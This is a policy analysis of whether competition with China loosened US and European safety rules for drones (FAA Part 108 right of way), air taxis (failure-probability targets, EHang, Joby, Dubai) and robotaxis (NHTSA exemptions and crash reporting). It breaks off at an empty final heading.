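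The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. Its substance was not yet public when Harrison (2026) reported the submission in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Congress had separately required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December. The FAA missed that deadline too, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

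### Who has to give way

Under Part 107, a drone must give way to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would reverse this in much of the low-altitude airspace. According to *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the FAA notice that reopened the comment period, the drone would have the right of way unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or was in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C). The drone would also have to give way over the most densely populated areas.

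Most aircraft broadcast their GPS position at least once a second through a system called ADS-B Out, and drones can receive the signal and steer away. But gliders, balloons, some helicopters and many crop dusters do not have to carry it, and some have no electrical system to power it. Outside the busiest airspace and the densest cities, the proposal would not require drones to detect these aircraft. The aircraft's pilot would have to see the drone and avoid it.

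A pilot would struggle to see a small drone in time to avoid it. If a crop duster flying at 60 metres a second meets a delivery drone coming the other way at 20, they close at 80 metres a second. A pilot who first notices the drone, which is a metre across, at 300 metres has less than four seconds before they meet. FAA guidance to pilots allows about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide and turn. To have that long, the pilot would need to spot the drone a kilometre away, where it looks about as wide as a pencil does from seven metres.

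More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the association of agricultural pilots, said many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. Helicopter operators objected to a provision that would give drones the right of way within 50 feet of structures such as power lines. VAI's *Part 108*, from their trade association, reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year that close to structures.

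The FAA's answer was to let any pilot keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable device. GAO found that no company made an earlier device of this kind, partly because of the cost, even though the FAA had set a standard for it. GAO also found that in 2024 tests of portable ADS-B units, the signal weakened depending on where the pilot mounted the unit in the cockpit. After proposing to take the right of way from pilots who lacked a device, the FAA asked the public in its January notice whether any suitable one was available.

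Drone companies have a reasonable case against the obvious alternative of requiring every drone to detect every aircraft. They told GAO that extra sensors add weight, which makes any collision worse. Other people GAO interviewed said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar ties the operator to one place. The FAA considered instead requiring all aircraft flying below 500 feet to broadcast their position, but rejected this because of the cost to their owners.

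The most useful criticism is Badgi's objection that the proposal ties the duty to detect other aircraft largely to the number of people on the ground. That number is a good guide to the harm a falling drone could do, but not to the risk of hitting a crop duster, which is most likely to be flying where hardly anyone lives.

### What proof the FAA would ask for

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 of the waivers that Part 108 would replace. Each applicant had to explain how it would detect and avoid other aircraft, and the agency had to find that the operation could be conducted safely.

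| | Waiver under Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest drone | Under 55 lb | Up to 1,320 lb |
| Proof about the drone | No design approval | Maker tests it against industry standards |
| Proof about the flights | Case-by-case review of the applicant's plan | Approval of an area and an approximate number of daily flights, with a fuller review for riskier operators |
| Staff | Licensed remote pilot | No FAA licence, and the operator is responsible for training |
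| Reports to the FAA | Serious injuries, or damage above $500 | Also flight hours, loss of control and malfunctions that take a drone off its route |

Part 108 would in one respect require more proof for a small drone than a waiver does, because someone would have to test the design against a standard. It would require less for a drone of 1,000 pounds. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that these aircraft would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry's analysis, likens the approach to the one for light sport aircraft, whose makers declare their own compliance. How reliable these declarations are depends on how demanding the industry standards turn out to be and whether the FAA checks the makers' tests.

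The old case-by-case waivers were also less thorough than they seem. GAO found that most relied on receiving ADS-B signals, which cannot detect an aircraft that does not broadcast them. The main protection for the pilot of a glider without ADS-B was that few drones flew beyond their operators' sight. A general rule with the same technical conditions would remove that protection by allowing more of these flights.

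The reporting requirements are the best part of the proposed Part 108 because they would provide data on how many hours drones fly. Investigators have confirmed only five mid-air collisions between drones and crewed aircraft in the United States since 2006, but nobody can calculate a collision rate without knowing those hours.

Some drone operators think the proposal is too strict. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the comments, industry groups complained that the FAA would stop issuing the waivers without giving holders a clear way to move to the new system, and that the proposal's emphasis on automation would in effect rule out manual control.

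### Limits on Chinese-made drones

The United States has also restricted the drones themselves. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, stopped approving new foreign-made models, though it later added exceptions. Part 108 would go further for flights out of the operator's sight. Badgi explains that it would admit a foreign drone only if its country of origin had a bilateral agreement with the United States. Critics call this a backdoor ban on Chinese makers such as DJI.

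The American restrictions on Chinese drones are security rules, and their supporters worry about data and about dependence on a rival's factories. The United States is competing with China here by keeping its products out rather than by loosening safety rules. The restrictions may ease the pressure for looser safety rules, since an American drone maker that no longer faces DJI at home has a weaker case for them. They could still affect safety indirectly if operators have to replace reliable drones with worse ones.

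### Whether competition weakened the rules

The first of the four tests, timing, gives little support to the idea of a race. The FAA's committee had recommended rules for small drones years before Amazon went to Canada, and the agency had drafted Part 108 before the President's order. Timing matters most for the change in right of way, because that part of Part 108 looks most like a weaker standard. The 2022 committee had already recommended that crewed aircraft without broadcasting equipment yield to drones. Drone companies sat on that committee and stood to gain from the change regardless of what other countries did. FAA officials told GAO that the recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft that cannot broadcast, yet the agency proposed a version with exceptions.

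If the FAA adopts the change as proposed, the pilot of an unequipped aircraft will have less protection than Part 107 gives now. But other governments were not loosening their rules at the same time. China was adding requirements, and European authorities still judge most flights beyond the pilot's sight operator by operator. Autonomy Global's *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*, a trade article, suggests that Europe could take an approach similar to Part 108's, in which case the United States will have moved first.

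For small drones, foreign competition seems to have affected dates and speeches much more than the content of the rules, and governments still tightened the rules for hobbyists. Domestic lobbying explains the right-of-way proposal better than foreign competition does, though the public documents cannot rule out that success abroad made the companies' request more persuasive in Washington.

The final text of Part 108 could change part of this conclusion. A rule requiring drones to detect every aircraft wherever crop dusters and helicopters commonly fly would leave little reason to say that safety standards had eroded. If the FAA keeps the reversed right of way and pilots still cannot buy the portable device, the agency will have weakened a safety standard, mainly at the request of the domestic industry.

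## Air taxis: China's first certificate and the gap between American and European standards

Air taxis are a clearer test of the idea of a regulatory race than small drones are, because China plainly certified one first. In October 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued a type certificate for the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft made by the Guangzhou company EHang. Three years later the FAA had still not certified an air taxi. If a rival's approval pushes regulators to accept less safety, American or European requirements should have loosened after October 2023.

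### What China approved

The EH216-S has no pilot and no controls in the cabin. It flies a preset route while staff on the ground supervise. The CAAC had no airworthiness rules for such an aircraft, so it wrote special conditions, which are requirements for a single design that existing rules do not fit. They took effect on 9 February 2022. The 32-page document covers flight performance, structures and construction, among other subjects (AIN, 2022). Later that year China presented the conditions to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System*, and hoped that other countries would use them as a reference.

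The FAA also wrote requirements for individual aircraft for its first air-taxi applicants, so the practice is not lax in itself, but it makes standards hard to compare. Regulators usually put the safety objective in the means of compliance, which are the agreed methods of proving that a design meets each rule. EHang (2023) announced that it and the CAAC had tailored those methods to the EH216-S as well. The probability of catastrophic failure that China accepted is therefore uncertain, and the certificate alone is poor evidence of whether China was laxer than other regulators or just as strict.

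The CAAC then approved EHang's production and the airworthiness of individual aircraft. In March 2025 it issued operator certificates to an EHang subsidiary and to a joint venture in Hefei. The certificates allowed much less than the announcements suggested. According to 50SkyShades' *EHang continues to promote operations and commercial deployment of EH216-S*, EHang and the CAAC agreed that in a first phase the company would post extra observers wherever the operators could not see the aircraft, watch new routes closely and keep the aircraft away from water. The company expected to lift these limits gradually.

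By August 2026 EHang still could not sell tickets to the public, a Chinese business newspaper reported (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). Visitors to a park in Hefei could book a trial flight through an app, but the centre there had no approval for commercial service. In late June a piloted light sport aircraft unrelated to EHang had crashed in China, after which officials became more cautious and the Hefei approval was delayed. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes slower approvals, deliveries and commercial launches across the whole low-altitude industry. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

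EHang reports nearly 100,000 safe flights by its EH216 series aircraft. If the average flight lasted ten minutes, the total is about 17,000 hours. An aircraft that crashed on average once every 5,600 hours would have about a one in 20 chance of flying that long without a crash. Small private aircraft in the United States have a fatal accident roughly once in 100,000 hours, so 17,000 hours is too short a record to establish that the EH216-S is as safe as those, let alone as safe as an airliner. The case for its safety has to rest on the evidence the CAAC reviewed, most of which outsiders have not seen.

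### Where one in a billion comes from

A catastrophic failure is one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Regulators accept such a failure only if it is "extremely improbable", and they attach a number to that phrase. The Air Current explains the reasoning behind the airliner's number, which began with accident rates in the 1970s, and behind the FAA's looser number for small single-engine aeroplanes:

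| Step | Airliners | Small single-engine aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accident rate | 4 per million flight hours | 1 fatal accident per 10,000 hours |
| Share due to system failures (a tenth) | 4 per 10 million | 1 per 100,000 |
| Target for the whole aircraft | 1 per 10 million | 1 per 100,000 |
| Assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Target for each condition | 1 per billion (10^-9) | 1 per million (10^-6) |

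A failure condition is one particular way the aircraft can fail, such as losing all flight control. The airliner target cuts the old rate of system-caused accidents by three quarters, on the principle that new technology should improve safety, while the small-aeroplane target only keeps the old rate from rising. The thousandfold difference between the two results therefore comes partly from a judgement that people tolerate more crashes in private flying, and partly from a claim that small aeroplanes have fewer ways to fail.

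The inputs are very rough. Nobody counted 100 catastrophic conditions in an airliner, and if there were 200, an airliner that met 10^-9 for each would miss the overall target by a factor of two. Flight experience can't confirm the result either, since the whole Boeing 737 family had logged only about 401 million hours by early 2022, after more than 50 years in service. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the service records of components, tests and simulations, and the 737 MAX showed that wrong assumptions can make the calculation wrong.

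The number has still been useful because it forces designers to build in backups, like the third attitude indicator that it required in helicopters.

### Two numbers for one phrase

EASA published its special condition for air taxis, SC-VTOL, in July 2019. For aircraft in private use away from cities, the safety targets vary with the number of seats. Any aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over a congested area, even a two-seater, must meet the same target as an airliner, a probability of 10^-9 for each catastrophic failure condition. No single failure may cause a catastrophe in these aircraft.

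The FAA used to settle its safety targets privately with each applicant. By early 2023, The Air Current's sources were reporting a target of at least 10^-8, or one failure in 100 million hours, for some flight-control and propulsion systems. Joby Aviation, a Californian company that makes a piloted air taxi with four passenger seats, is the American applicant closest to certification. In May 2025 The Air Current reported that the FAA was holding aircraft like Joby's to 10^-8.

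The FAA and EASA both use the words "extremely improbable" in their requirements, so comparing only the rulebooks would not reveal the disagreement. There is a similar gap over software. Aviation standards grade the rigour of software development from A to E. EASA requires level A where a fault could be catastrophic, while the FAA was reported to accept level B for some systems.

Each regulator has in effect asked air taxis to match the helicopters that already do the same job in its territory. In the United States, single-engine helicopters certified at 10^-6 to 10^-8 may carry paying passengers over most cities. In Europe, usually only multi-engine helicopters certified to 10^-9 may do so. Joby's aircraft weighs about 5,300 pounds, and the FAA's 2017 helicopter policy sets 10^-8 for a single-turbine helicopter of that weight. By the baseline suggested earlier for new machines, neither regulator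 has weakened a standard.

### What a factor of ten is worth

Wisk, a company developing self-flying air taxis, has projected 14 million flights a year within five years of certification. If each flight lasts 15 minutes, that is 3.5 million flight hours a year. Suppose each aircraft has ten catastrophic failure conditions, and each occurs exactly as often as the regulator allows. The expected number of catastrophic failures a year is then

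3.5 million hours × 10 conditions × 10^-8 = 0.35

at the American figure, or about one every three years. At the European figure it is 0.035, about one every 29 years.

The assumption of ten conditions matters as much as the choice of standard:

| Expected catastrophic failures a year | Each condition at 10^-8 | Each condition at 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 conditions per aircraft | 0.35 | 0.035 |
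| 100 conditions per aircraft | 3.5 | 0.35 |

With ten conditions, an aircraft that meets the American figure has a total risk of 10^-7 an hour, which is the whole-aircraft target for airliners. With 100 conditions, the risk is ten times higher. So the dispute is partly about how complicated an air taxi is. An electric aircraft has no combustion engine and often no mechanical transmission or hydraulics, so it avoids many of the ways a helicopter can fail. But it depends on computers to stay in the air, and engineers have less experience with the ways its batteries can fail. The number of conditions probably differs between designs, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for all of them.

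EASA's main reason for the 10^-9 standard is scale. Air-taxi companies were promising thousands of aircraft over crowded cities, and a failure rate that is tolerable for a few hundred helicopters might not be tolerable for thousands of air taxis. Trust is also a concern. Dirk Hoke, then chief executive of the German company Volocopter, told The Air Current that after one failure "we all go back to step one".

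Supporters of the American figure reply that the multiplication overstates the deaths, because regulators ground a model or order a fix after one or two catastrophic failures. That objection is fair for the second decade of the calculation but not for the first crash. It also holds only if investigators find the cause quickly and governments are willing to ground a fleet that a city has come to rely on.

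Their better argument is about accidents that system failures don't cause. System failures caused only about a tenth of the accidents in the original derivation, and loss of control by the pilot is a leading cause of death in small aircraft. If air taxis had the fatal accident rate of small private aircraft today, 3.5 million hours a year would lead to about 35 fatal accidents. Tightening the standard from 10^-8 to 10^-9 would prevent about 0.3 of them, while software that prevented 1% of the 35 would prevent slightly more. Walter Desrosier of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association argued that a protective feature certified to 10^-8 or 10^-7 could improve overall safety if it helped the pilot.

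If companies fly air taxis as carefully as airlines fly jets, the other accidents would number well under one a year, and 0.3 would be a large share of the total. The FAA's figure also doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer will spend what it saves on helping the pilot. The company might open more routes instead. The argument is also weak for aircraft with no pilot, such as Wisk's or EHang's, because the extra software would have nobody to help and nobody could take over when it fails.

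A safety target that became stricter as fleets grew would address some of each side's concerns. But it would be hard to apply, because adding a third independent system to a finished aircraft means redesigning it and recertifying much of it.

### Who gains from each standard

The disagreement became public in the last days of 2022, when the FAA was collecting comments on its proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft. EASA and the European manufacturers Airbus, Lilium, Vertical Aerospace and Volocopter insisted on 10^-9. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) pointed out that the FAA already applied 10^-9 and level A software to its largest class of small aeroplanes, the commuter category, and asked why an aircraft meant for commercial passengers should be held to a lower standard.

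Their comments were slightly misdirected, since airworthiness criteria do not normally contain these numbers. But the European companies had committed themselves to 10^-9 and would have to pay to meet it. Unless Joby had to do the same, it could reach the market sooner and at lower cost. Airbus had an extra reason to prefer the stricter figure, because a large company in no hurry can bear the cost more easily than a start-up can.

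Certification delays are expensive for a start-up. *Joby Gains 4% on Revenue Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Joby had $2.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and expected to use about $400 million in the second half of the year. At that rate, each extra year of certification costs Joby about $800 million, and its money lasts less than three years. A company in that position has a strong financial reason to believe, sincerely, that 10^-8 is enough.

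Commercial interest doesn't explain every position. Wisk, an American company, argued for 10^-9 or an equivalent level of safety. It was a well-funded Boeing venture, but it also planned to fly without a pilot and on a very large scale, where the stricter figure makes most sense. Its position may soon matter less. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026) reported in November that Archer Aviation, Joby's main American rival, had all but one of the approvals it needed to buy Wisk. Archer's own aircraft, Midnight, has a pilot.

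Stéphane Fymat of Honeywell, a supplier with European customers and investments in Lilium and Vertical, asked senators to require common standards with EASA and Britain by 2024. He accepted that the FAA could keep a range of targets, as long as its 10^-9 target matched Europe's and it automatically validated aircraft that met it. That would have given European manufacturers an easy route into the United States without loosening any standards.

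### Attempts to close the gap

In June 2024 the FAA published draft general criteria for air taxis, to replace its case-by-case ones, and EASA issued a revised SC-VTOL. The two agencies had coordinated the documents. EASA raised its weight limit from 3,175 kg to 5,700 kg, matching the FAA's limit of 12,500 pounds, and the agencies brought several technical requirements closer together. These changes made it easier for a company to design one aircraft for both markets, but the agencies still disagreed on the safety objective. The Air Current reported in May 2025 that both sides had shown few signs of compromise.

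The 2025 agreement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand addressed the same problem without the EU. Under the National Aviation Authorities Network's *Roadmap for advanced air mobility aircraft type certification* (2025), an importing country should normally accept the issuing authority's findings wherever the two countries' requirements are the same. For four of the five American applicants sampled, about 60% of the requirements came from existing rules, so regulators don't need to debate many of them again.

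The remaining differences are mostly between the FAA's criteria and SC-VTOL, because Britain adopted the European standard after it left the EU. The network wants the two sets of rules to converge. Its timeline runs from July 2025 to July 2027 and includes a second edition of the roadmap, but the authorities admit that they cannot yet fully quantify the dates. Even if they agree on almost everything else, they could still disagree about the 10^-8 figure, because it belongs to the means of compliance, where the network hopes for mutual acceptance and has the most left to do.

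Britain is therefore the most interesting place to look for a race to lower standards. Its written standard was stricter than the American one, a domestic manufacturer was designing to it, and Britain had a new partnership with the United States. In May 2025 Joby and Vertical, which is based in Bristol, told their investors different things about the CAA's position. If Britain accepted the American figure of 10^-8, Joby could sell there without redesigning its aircraft, and Vertical would have spent money meeting a standard that its competitor could skip. Even if the CAA described it as convergence, accepting that figure would be a real example of a regulator loosening a standard to stay close to a larger market.

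Europe's air-taxi industry was already under severe economic pressure. Lilium's main companies filed for insolvency in October 2024, after Germany's parliament failed to back a loan guarantee, and Volocopter followed in December. Airbus paused its air-taxi project a month later. Archer later bought Lilium's patents, and a Chinese-owned aircraft maker took over Volocopter. Under the theory of a race to the bottom, a government should start to loosen its standards when an industry threatens to move abroad, and parts of this one were already being sold abroad.

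EASA did not change its 10^-9 standard in response, at least in the months that followed. That is fairly good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but it is not conclusive, because failed companies no longer lobby. The surviving ones, such as Vertical, had already designed for that standard and had good reason to want their competitors to do the same.

The stricter standard probably added to the cost of certification, but the two companies became insolvent mainly because they ran out of investors before they had anything to sell. Hyundai's American air-taxi subsidiary, Supernal, also paused its programme in 2025, even though it was working under the FAA's rules.

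The American companies did not follow the California effect either. It predicts that if a second version of an aircraft is expensive, they would design to 10^-9 from the beginning and sell one aircraft everywhere. Joby instead chose the home market first. According to The Air Current, the reasoning is that a start-up has to reach some market before it runs out of money, and can use its experience in service to persuade foreign regulators later or to improve the aircraft for them. In the terms of the enclosure example, Europe looked too small and too distant to be worth waiting for, though that may change once there is a European market that the companies could lose.

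### Flights before certification

The pressure to be first has affected when aircraft may fly more than how safe they must be. Dubai is the clearest example. EconoTimes' *Dubai Sets Provisional Q2 2027 Target for Air-Taxi Service* (2026) reports that the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority has given Joby the exclusive right to operate air taxis there for six years from the start of service. The authority has said that commercial flights could begin before Joby has its American type certificate. Browning (2026), in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, explains that the local process would draw on data the FAA has already validated, but that the national regulator, the General Civil Aviation Authority, must still assess the aircraft against its own requirements.

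This arrangement can be sound or careless depending on which data are missing. The FAA certifies an aircraft in five stages. In the fourth, the company carries out its tests and analyses and the FAA reviews them. In the fifth, FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Moadel reports that by 30 October 2026 Joby had finished 83% of its fourth-stage work and the FAA had finished 78% of its own. Both had also begun some of the fifth-stage tests that count towards the certificate. A regulator in the Gulf that relied on this work would have most of the evidence, but finishing 78% of the tasks does not provide 78% of the assurance, because companies often leave difficult tests until late and a single bad result can require a redesign.

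Dubai would therefore require less proof than the FAA before allowing paying passengers, unless its own regulator required the missing proof. The National's *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (2026) reports that the service is expected to start with two aircraft on one route, which would limit the harm from a mistake. But if each flew 1,000 hours a year, a model that crashed on average once every 10,000 hours would probably get through its first year without an accident. An accident-free first year would therefore be no reason to relax the remaining checks.

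The United States created its own route to early flights in June 2025. The executive order that set a deadline for the drone rule also established the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, in which state and local governments work with companies to fly air taxis before the FAA has fully certified them. The order called for at least five projects. The program was openly aimed at international competition, but it did not change the safety objective or the evidence a company needs for a type certificate.

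American law also keeps paying passengers out of most uncertified aircraft. In November 2026 the FAA gave Archer a market-survey certificate, which would allow piloted Midnight flights in Los Angeles within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026). This is an experimental certificate of a kind that manufacturers have long used to show new aircraft to customers. The rules for experimental aircraft prohibit carrying people for hire and generally restrict flights over densely populated areas unless the FAA authorises them. An aircraft with such a certificate has not passed the tests for commercial service, so a demonstration over Los Angeles would not be evidence that it meets those standards.

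Early flights can show pilots and air traffic controllers how the aircraft behave near busy airports, and show cities how long charging takes and how loud landings are. The flights could also make it harder for a regulator to refuse final approval. Once a city has built the landing sites and a minister has ridden in the aircraft, a regulator who asks for another six months of battery tests may be seen as an obstacle. I know of no document showing that this has happened with an air taxi, and the programme was too new in 2026 for anyone to tell.

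### Where the launches stood at the end of 2026

So far the early starters have been delayed. In February 2026, Joby Aviation expected to carry its first passengers in Dubai that year (*Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results*, 2026). In July it still described itself as on track for commercial flights by the end of the year (Aviation Week, *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*, 2026). By November the target was the first half of 2027, and a Dubai official narrowed it to the second quarter.

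Ground facilities did not cause the delay. Certified landing sites were in place at both ends of Dubai's first route, between the Marina and the international airport, and Addison Ferrell of Skyports, which built them, told Browning that the infrastructure was ready for a flight that same day. Dubai still needed the aircraft and the approvals. The delay suggests that the Emirates' regulator was not approving the aircraft without scrutiny, though a shortage of finished aircraft could also explain it.

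Archer was further behind. Tilting-propeller aircraft such as its Midnight take off like helicopters and then fly forward on their wings, and the transition between the two is among the most dangerous parts of the flight. Archer had not yet made this transition with a pilot on board when it reported its results on 9 November 2026. Its chief executive, Adam Goldstein, aimed to do so by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026).

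China had certified its aircraft three years earlier, but the public could not buy a ticket for an ordinary air-taxi service there or in the United States. The type certificate gave China a smaller lead than it seemed to in 2023.

### Whether China's certificate moved anyone

The timing rules out the simplest version of a race, in which China's certificate led American or European regulators to loosen their standards. EASA chose 10^-9 in 2019, four years before China certified the EH216-S. The FAA was already open to 10^-8 in early 2023 and still used it in 2025. No American or European safety objective is known to have changed in between. American officials could have anticipated the certificate, since China published the special conditions in February 2022, but the FAA had been applying looser figures to small aircraft for years and had extended them to helicopters in 2017.

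Earlier domestic plans also explain part of the hurry. In July 2023, three months before the Chinese certificate, the FAA published a plan for air-taxi services at one or more sites by 2028, the year of the Los Angeles Olympics. The 2025 pilot programme went further and started sooner. Competition may well explain the difference, since Joby was beginning piloted flights in Dubai that same month and the White House was talking about American leadership.

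The changes mostly affected speed and permission to fly before certification. They lowered neither the safety level nor the proof required for a type certificate. China's actions also do not fit a race to lower standards, because it slowed its approvals after the crash of June 2026 while American officials were trying to speed up.

The Chinese certificate may matter more in countries with small aviation authorities. EHang is offering foreign regulators a "Fast Track" based on its Chinese certificates and operating experience, and hopes this will cut a process of several years to months. 吴 reports that Sri Lanka was the first country to take it up, and that EHang hoped for an operating certificate in Thailand by the end of 2026. EHang (2026) also described regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) in Thailand and Hong Kong. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To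 Vietnam Amid China Delay* reports that the company has taken the sandbox approach to Vietnam too.

A regulator with few engineers may reasonably rely on the CAAC's findings, as many rely on the FAA's. But the CAAC has placed limits on the EH216-S in China and has so far refused to let EHang sell tickets for it. If a foreign regulator accepts the certificate without those limits, passengers in its country will get less protection than visitors to the park in Hefei. Competition for a new industry could spread a lower standard in this way even if China, the United States and Europe didn't change any of their rules.

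## Robotaxis in the United States: rules loosened in the name of competition with China

American officials have linked driverless cars to China more directly than they have drones or air taxis. Sean Duffy spoke of a race with China when the Transportation Department released its plan for driverless cars, the Automated Vehicle Framework, on 24 April 2025. Over the next eighteen months the department loosened several federal rules and proposed to loosen more. If foreign competition weakens safety standards for any of the three, the effect should be easiest to see in American rules for driverless cars.

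US officials in 2025 were protecting a lead, however, and had no Chinese approval to match. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Chinese cities first let a company charge for such rides in 2022.

### What Washington changed

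The framework set priorities and changed no rule by itself. The changes came with it or after it:

| Change | Before | After | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing exemption, April 2025 | Covered only imported cars | Covers American-built cars too | Who is exempt |
| Crash reports, June 2025 | Companies reported even scrapes | Companies skip most minor damage and may ask to keep some details confidential | Reporting |
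| Wipers, gear display and brake pedal, proposed in 2026 | Every car needs them | Cars that no human can drive would not | Equipment |
| Steering wheel | Some standards assume one | No formal proposal yet | Nothing so far |
| Withdrawal of AV STEP, June 2026 | A 2025 proposal to trade exemptions for more data | No such programme | Proof that NHTSA might have collected |
| Zoox, July 2026 | Free rides only | Up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, with fares | Who is exempt |

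Foreign competition best explains the first change, because the old programme had pushed American companies to build prototypes abroad. But Zoox, the first company to benefit, had a domestic problem to solve. It had certified that its car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. After investigating, NHTSA sent Zoox an inspection report in December 2024 listing several apparent violations. NHTSA records that Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, after talks with the agency, and received it on 4 August. NHTSA required the company to cover or remove every statement that the car complied, and barred it from charging fares.

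The agency arguably supervised Zoox more closely after August 2025, though a critic could say that it rewarded the company for breaking the rules. Zoox had already been running the car on public roads based on its own certification, and it then ran under written conditions that the agency could enforce.

### Lighter crash reports

The reporting changes matter more because NHTSA relies heavily on crash data. The April 2025 order exempts most minor damage in Level 2 cars from reporting. According to Scientific American, it also lets companies ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, or the written account of what happened. Tesla was already marking its written accounts as confidential before 2025, so this part of the order may have changed practice less than its wording suggests.

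Tesla was also the obvious domestic beneficiary, because it sells more partly automated cars than any other company in the United States and so files many of the reports. Condon notes that Elon Musk, its chief executive and then an adviser to President Trump, had criticised the rule as burdensome and unfair. Being excused from reporting minor crashes does little to help an American company compete with a Chinese one, so Tesla's complaint explains this change better than competition with China does.

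The higher threshold for reporting damage has some justification for Level 4 cars. Under the old rule, a robotaxi scraping its underside on the way into a car park counted as a reportable crash, while a human driver who did the same would report nothing. IIHS says the thresholds for robotaxis and human drivers are now closer together, which makes comparison easier.

### Equipment for a driver who isn't there

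The proposals on wipers, gear displays and brake pedals come from a much older project. By the late 2010s NHTSA was publishing research volumes that reviewed the federal standards to find those that blocked driverless designs. The footnotes of the March 2026 gear-display proposal (NHTSA 2026) cite notices going back to 2018. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the agency proposed adapting its crash-protection standards to cars without driving controls, and it finished that rule in 2022 under President Biden. Officials talked about American leadership in 2020 too, but both parties carried the project through three administrations, so competition with China isn't needed to explain it. When NHTSA announced the latest round, it gave a simpler reason, that the standards "were written for vehicles with human drivers".

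Those standards hindered General Motors, a domestic company. In 2018 it asked NHTSA for permission to deploy a car without a steering wheel. It made another request in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle built by its robotaxi company, Cruise. NHTSA still had not decided when GM dropped the vehicle in 2024. Transport Topics attributes GM's decision to drop it partly to uncertainty over the missing controls. GM would have wanted an answer from NHTSA regardless of what China did.

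President Trump's January 2025 deregulation order supplied another domestic motive. It requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation, and *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the department classes its rewriting of the car standards as deregulatory. Dropping the requirement for a gear display in vehicles without drivers is an easy way to help meet the ten-for-one rule.

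The brake-pedal proposal would keep the required stopping distances, but according to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA would start measuring when the software sends the braking command instead of when a foot presses the pedal. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so software that took a second too long to send the command would pass the brake test but could still hit a pedestrian.

The plan for mirrors is better. The current standard checks whether a driver can see test cylinders placed behind and beside the car, and according to Sidley, NHTSA intends to require a driverless car to detect the same cylinders. That keeps the purpose of the rule and drops only the mirror. The wiper proposal includes no replacement test. NHTSA reasons that wipers and defrosters help a human driver see the road, and these cars have no human driver. But a camera behind a wet or frosted windscreen also needs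 a clear view. Manufacturers may keep the wipers, and most probably will if their cameras depend on them, but no federal test would check that the cameras can see in the rain.

NHTSA has gone less far on steering wheels than headlines suggest. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that it would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement but gave no timing. The July agenda lists only a change to the stability-control standard, whose test assumes that someone turns a steering wheel.

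In October NHTSA proposed lighting rules for automated cars, including rules for the cyan lamps that show a car is driving itself. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspects that the package favours Tesla, which has begun making the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The suspicion is reasonable, although Zoox's car would benefit too.

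### Zoox's commercial exemption

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to charge for rides in a car that does not meet all federal safety standards. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lamps, rear visibility and brakes, until 31 July 2028. A law that predates driverless cars by decades caps the exemption at 2,500 cars a year. NHTSA had used the same exemption power in 2020 to let Nuro deploy small driverless delivery vehicles.

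Zoox waited about ten months for its answer, while GM waited more than two years for one on its Origin without getting it. The framework probably helped speed up the Zoox decision. Over a hundred people and organisations commented. Inside Global Tech (2026) lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups among the supporters, and organised labour among the critics.

The exemption's conditions are stricter than the announcement's language about cutting red tape suggests. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about crashes and about cars that stop where they shouldn't, publish maps of where it operates, keep its remote operators in the United States, and not sell the cars to the public. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Morrison was confident that the car's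 equipment exceeds what the waived standards require, but said the agency still wanted to check how the car drives.

Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so the company needs no exemption and is not subject to these conditions. Zoox's exemption from equipment rules has therefore given the federal government more say over how Zoox's cars drive than it has over Waymo's much larger fleet. Reason, however, raises the concern that oversight designed around one company's car will favour that company when NHTSA writes standards for everyone.

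### The standard that does not exist yet

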